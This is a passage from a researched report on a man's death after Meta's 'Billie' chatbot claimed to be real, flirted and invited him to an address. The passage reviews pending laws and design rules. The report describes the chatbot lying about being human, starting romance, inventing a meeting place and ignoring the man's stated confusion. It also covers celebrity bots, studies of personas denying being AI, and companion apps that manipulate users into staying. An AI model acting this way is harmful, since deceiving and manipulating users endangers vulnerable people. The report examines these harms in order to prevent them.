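| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Notice if a reasonable person could be misled; regular reminders for minors | In force since January 2026 |
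| GUARD Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Mainly minors | No companions for minors; for all users, repeated notices and no claim to be human | Introduced October 2025 |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Minors | Clear notice that the chatbot is AI | Introduced December 2025 |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | All users | Notice at the start and at regular intervals; no false claim to be human | Introduced July 2026 |
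| People First Chatbot Act | All users | Companies must make clear that chatbots are not people | Introduced July 2026 |

The reasonable-person test in Maine's and California's laws would have been a problem in Wongbandue's case. Meta could argue that a reasonable person would have seen the opening notice and the letters "AI" under Billie's name. The test may leave out people with impaired judgement, who are the most likely to be confused. New York's law has no such test, but it took effect more than seven months after his death and probably would not have covered his conversation in New Jersey.

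Hawley's GUARD Act is a children's bill, but it would also have applied to Billie because its ban on claiming to be human covers chatbots talking to adults. A separate bill with the same abbreviation, the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act from Scott, Gillibrand and Katie Britt, would train police to deal with financial scams. New Jersey's other senator, Andy Kim, introduced a companion chatbot bill with Jon Husted of Ohio in July 2026. According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), it would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, measures that would not have protected Wongbandue, an adult constituent of Kim's.

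The Senior Chatbot Protection Act has the closest connection to the case. Senator Mark Kelly introduced it with Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, and *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from Kelly's office, mentions the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man. Despite the bill's name, its protections do not depend on age, and companies would not have to find out users' ages.

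Billie's claim "I'm REAL" would have violated this bill. Meta would also have had to take reasonable steps against designs that exploit "age-related cognitive limitations or impairments", though a lawyer could dispute whether the effects of a stroke count as age-related. Other parts of the conversation would have remained lawful. The bill does not forbid romantic role play with adults, and its listed duties do not include a ban on inventing an address or proposing a meeting. It would require extra warnings when someone seeks guidance on a "high-stakes decision", but its definition covers health care, estate planning, guardianship and money, which do not obviously include a trip to meet a stranger.

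The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation of its protections. The FTC would normally have to give a company 60 days to fix a first violation, but not if the company had deceived people intentionally or created a substantial risk of imminent harm. By the end of August 2026 the only step recorded in LegiScan's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) was the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

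The People First model text would let users sue companies that break its disclosure rules. Winters (2026) reports in *The AI Deception Machine* that lawmakers introduced versions of it in the House and in nine states in 2026. Lawsuits have been important in other chatbot cases, and all three parents at Hawley's hearing had brought one. The senators mention no suit by Wongbandue's family in their letters about him.

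Horwitz reported that Meta supported a federal ban on state AI regulation, which failed in Congress in the summer of 2025. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses at the September hearing whether anyone favoured such a ban, and none did. Companies have since worked on the state laws themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to word the rules to exempt some of their main products. Exemptions could matter a great deal for Messenger, since people use it mainly to talk to each other and a chatbot like Billie is only one feature.

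## Design changes that might have prevented the death, and how well they are tested

Four months after Wongbandue died, Meta's characters were still inviting users to meet them, as Reuters found in test chats, so Billie's replies to him were not a single lapse. The reporter had not asked to meet anyone, so the invitations did not depend on Wongbandue's confusion or garbled messages.

A second test followed in late August 2025. For Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, Horwitz spent several weeks observing chatbots that imitated famous people on Meta's platforms. They often insisted they were the real stars and invited the test user to meet them, and they routinely made sexual advances. Users had made many of them, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made two of the Taylor Swift chatbots, which invited the test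 user to the singer's Nashville home and her tour bus. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the employee's chatbots were part of product testing. Counters on the employee's chatbots showed more than 10 million interactions.

Stone also said that celebrity characters were acceptable if Meta labelled them as parodies. But a chatbot that says it is the real singer contradicts its parody label, just as Billie contradicted the letters "AI" under her name.

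Neither article gives the number of test chats or the share in which a chatbot claimed to be real, so "often" and "routinely" cannot be converted into a rate. The tester also steered some of the conversations, for instance by telling a Swift chatbot that he was single. The 10 million figure shows that the employee's chatbots reached many people, but not how many of them received an invitation or believed one. Finding that out would require Meta's logs or a random sample of real conversations. The tests do show that the behaviour recurred across characters and over several months, so it is a reasonable target for design rules.

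### Never claim to be human

Under this rule, when Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot would have told him that she was a computer program. Most language models will disclose that they are AI when they have no persona, but many stop doing so once they have one.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, gave six text models different instructions and asked each 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?". One was Meta's Llama 3.3, though it is unknown whether Billie ran on a similar model. Most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time when told to be a helpful assistant. The rate fell below 50% in most models when they were told to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane, although nothing in the instruction told them to lie. Adding an order never to admit to being AI reduced the rate to below 1.5% in every model.

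The UK AI Security Institute, where Gausen and Wallbridge work, also produced *RealityTest* (2026), which used questions written by members of the public. Across 17 text models playing roles such as a companion or a customer service agent, the share of honest answers to direct questions ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

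Only 31% of the people who wrote questions for *RealityTest* asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Fewer did so in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. Wongbandue did ask, but he used the word "real", which leaves room for an evasive answer. Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", which a chatbot may answer in character. A rule would have protected Wongbandue only if it treated "Are you real?" as a question about identity.

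Adding one sentence to a chatbot's instructions can make it disclose that it is an AI more often, but not reliably. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), Gausen and colleagues asked 16 models playing experts, such as a neurosurgeon, where their knowledge came from. Telling the models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. Because a third of replies still failed to disclose even with the more specific instruction, the researchers suggest training models to disclose, or adding a filter that recognises identity questions and ensures truthful answers. They tested neither. Meta would be well placed to do both for a character like Billie, since it controls the model, the persona and the app.

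Requiring an honest answer when someone asks whether a chatbot is real need not spoil the illusion for people who enjoy role play, because they can choose not to ask. However, the rule does not help people who never think to ask. The studies graded models' replies but did not follow anyone who had believed in a persona and then learned the truth, so Julie Wongbandue's view that an honest answer would probably have deterred her father remains untested.

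### Keep the AI disclosure in view

New York's rule requiring a notice at the start and at least every three hours would have changed little in Wongbandue's chat. It already opened with a notice, which soon scrolled out of view, and the whole exchange was only about a thousand words long. Even if he had typed every word himself at ten words a minute, he would have finished in an hour and forty minutes, before the first reminder was due.

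The messages in the published account are undated, so he may have sent them over several days. Each new session might then have counted as a new conversation and shown the opening notice again. That would have helped a little, but a repeated notice can scroll out of view as easily as the first.

A better AI label would read "This is a computer program, not a person" and stay fixed at the top of the chat, in type as large as the messages. The wording matters as well as the position, because Wongbandue's wife did not understand the term "AI" when their daughter Julie used it. Meta could also remove the blue check mark from its chatbots' profiles.

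There is little direct evidence that even this would work, because experiments on labels have mostly involved people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the participants who saw an AI label remembered it afterwards. But 98% of those who saw no label also knew that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered a label that had never appeared. The experiment could therefore show little about whether a label helps people who mistake a chatbot for a person.

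*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, in a study of 2,610 people. A basic AI disclosure did not measurably change how people saw the chatbot. A label that warned of the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is some reason to prefer a specific warning to the letters "AI" alone, but the study did not test whether a label helps someone who believes the chatbot is a person.

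Older people may need more help recognizing AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), younger participants were better than older ones at telling AI speech from human speech, perhaps because they had more experience with AI. Wongbandue was reading text, so the result is only suggestive in his case.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that reminding users a chatbot is not human can do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think a reminder could make an isolated person even lonelier if the chatbot is their only source of support, and in the most extreme cases could encourage suicidal thoughts. They also point out that people often confide in chatbots because a machine will not judge them, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.

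The paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, and it concerns people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot", which Wongbandue apparently did not. But the same app serves both groups, and Meta cannot always tell them apart. A fixed line seems a sensible compromise because someone in doubt can see it, and it does not interrupt an emotional conversation.

### Do not start romance unprompted

Under this rule, the chatbot would have kept to the role of a sister, which is how Wongbandue first saw Billie. It would not have asked about a sleepover or said it had feelings beyond sisterly love.

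The best evidence comes from two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, another Meta model, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The versions that did so more strongly showed more personality and simulated emotion, and claimed experiences of their own. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

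Participants who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and felt about 10 points more understood. They did not find these versions more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. The trials did not test romance, and a month of short daily chats is very different from Wongbandue's thousand-word exchange. The results support caution about simulated affection in general more than they support this particular rule.

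These results also bear on former Meta researcher Alison Lee's argument that companies blur the line between relationships and products to keep people engaged. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. A company that trains its chatbots on immediate reactions will therefore overestimate how much people want this behaviour in the long run.

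Unwanted advances have also bothered users of the companion chatbot Replika. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, found 800 complaints of unsolicited sexual behaviour by the chatbot among 35,105 negative reviews on the Google Play Store. People who write negative reviews are not typical users, so this does not show how many users had the experience.

Lee now directs research and design at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that has published guidelines for social chatbots. According to Horwitz's article, which the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce, the guidelines caution against chatbots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualised interactions. Billie did the first two and came close to the third by asking about a sleepover and a kiss. The guidelines are for products that children use, but none of the three cautions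 depends on the user being a child.

Adults are entitled to choose romantic role play, and this rule would let them while stopping the chatbot from starting it. It is harder to decide what counts as a request. Someone grading the chat might read Wongbandue's promise of "a wonderful time" as flirtation and conclude that Billie was following his lead. A setting that stays off until the user turns it on would avoid this guesswork, but the chatbot would have to follow it reliably. In 85 of the Replika complaints, the chatbot carried on despite users' attempts to correct or control it.

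### Do not propose meetings or give addresses

This rule covers the offer to visit New Jersey, the promise of an unlocked door, the address and the door code. When Wongbandue offered to visit, the chatbot would have had to answer that there was nobody to meet. This is the only one of the five that could have left him with nowhere to go even if he still believed that Billie was a woman.

No one seems to have published an experiment on chatbots that propose meetings. The closest research is on what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave. Wongbandue's suggestion to "wait and see" was a similar attempt to pull back, though he was not saying goodbye.

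In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps after short conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with some making the user feel guilty for leaving and others hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

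The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages when the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, and 3.6 when it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Guilt and pressure also kept people talking, though less effectively. People did not stay because they enjoyed the conversation, and many answered out of politeness while repeating that they had to go. These participants knew they were in a study with a chatbot and had an "End Conversation" button. The experiment shows that a well-timed message can keep people chatting, but it did not test whether a message could get them to travel.

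A milder pattern is ending every turn with a question. Participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that always asked another question. Several of the messages Horwitz quotes from Billie end this way, including the ones about a sleepover, an offer to visit and a kiss at the door. Each invited Wongbandue to take the story further.

A chatbot should not tell a user that its character will be at a place in the real world. A ban on all talk of meetings would be too broad, because couples in stories go on dates and people reasonably ask chatbots for restaurant addresses. Under the narrower rule, a chatbot could still recommend Blu33, as long as it did not offer to be Wongbandue's date there. A filter could check replies for invitations and street addresses before the user sees them. It would make mistakes, mostly with fiction, but wrongly blocking an address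 in a love story does little harm compared with a user setting out to meet a chatbot.

### Change behaviour when a user shows confusion

Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had suffered a stroke and was confused, but it kept flirting. Under this rule, it would have dropped the persona, explained in simple words what it was and perhaps encouraged him to talk to his family. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how models handle companionship, classifies such replies as "boundary maintaining".

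No published test seems to show whether a chatbot can make this change reliably, or whether the change helps. Research on detecting impairment is more advanced but not encouraging for this purpose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of work on dementia, describes a system in which GPT-4 classified transcripts as normal or as suggesting mild cognitive impairment. On 52 transcripts, it correctly identified 77% of the impaired cases and 83% of the others.

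At those rates, the system would raise many false alarms among ordinary users. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 users had such an impairment. The system would correctly flag 385 of them and miss 115. It would also wrongly flag 1,615 of the other 9,500, so about four out of five people it flagged would have no such impairment. The true error rates could be higher or lower, because the sample was so small.

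This kind of monitoring also means inferring a medical condition from private messages. A company could misuse or leak the result, and many adults would be appalled if an app alerted their children to a romantic conversation. In *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, a hospice nurse warned that people with dementia may easily confuse AI output with reality. But the staff asked who, if a tool had to adapt to the severity of a person's dementia, would decide how severe it was.

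A chatbot could have recognised Wongbandue's confusion without diagnosing him, because he said he was confused and asked more than once whether Billie was real. It could respond to such statements in the conversation, without storing a judgement about the user's health or contacting anyone. If it misread a joke as confusion, the user would get one unnecessary explanation. This approach would miss people who are confused but do not say so. Alerts to relatives might catch some of them, but it would be better to use alerts only for people who have agreed to them in advance.

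### The case for companion chatbots

Neither Linda Wongbandue nor Lee wants to abolish companion chatbots. Linda told Horwitz that many people her age have depression and that it would be fine for AI to help someone "out of a slump", but she objected to the romance. Lee saw nothing inherently bad in using a chatbot to rant about the day or get advice without judgement.

Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) also reported benefits, including emotional support, better moods and less loneliness, although some described dependence and withdrawal from other people. Those who confided more in chatbots they used for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, but this may be because unhappy people confide more.

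Results among older people are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. Other differences between frequent and infrequent users could explain this result. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no statistically significant reduction in loneliness. The trials' results varied so much that the pooled result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

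*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games in a three-week experiment. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which counts against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

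These findings are a good reason not to ban AI companions for older adults, but they give little reason to resist the five rules, because people who signed up for Replika or bought a smart speaker knew they were using a machine. Any comfort they got did not depend on the machine posing as a woman with an apartment in New York.
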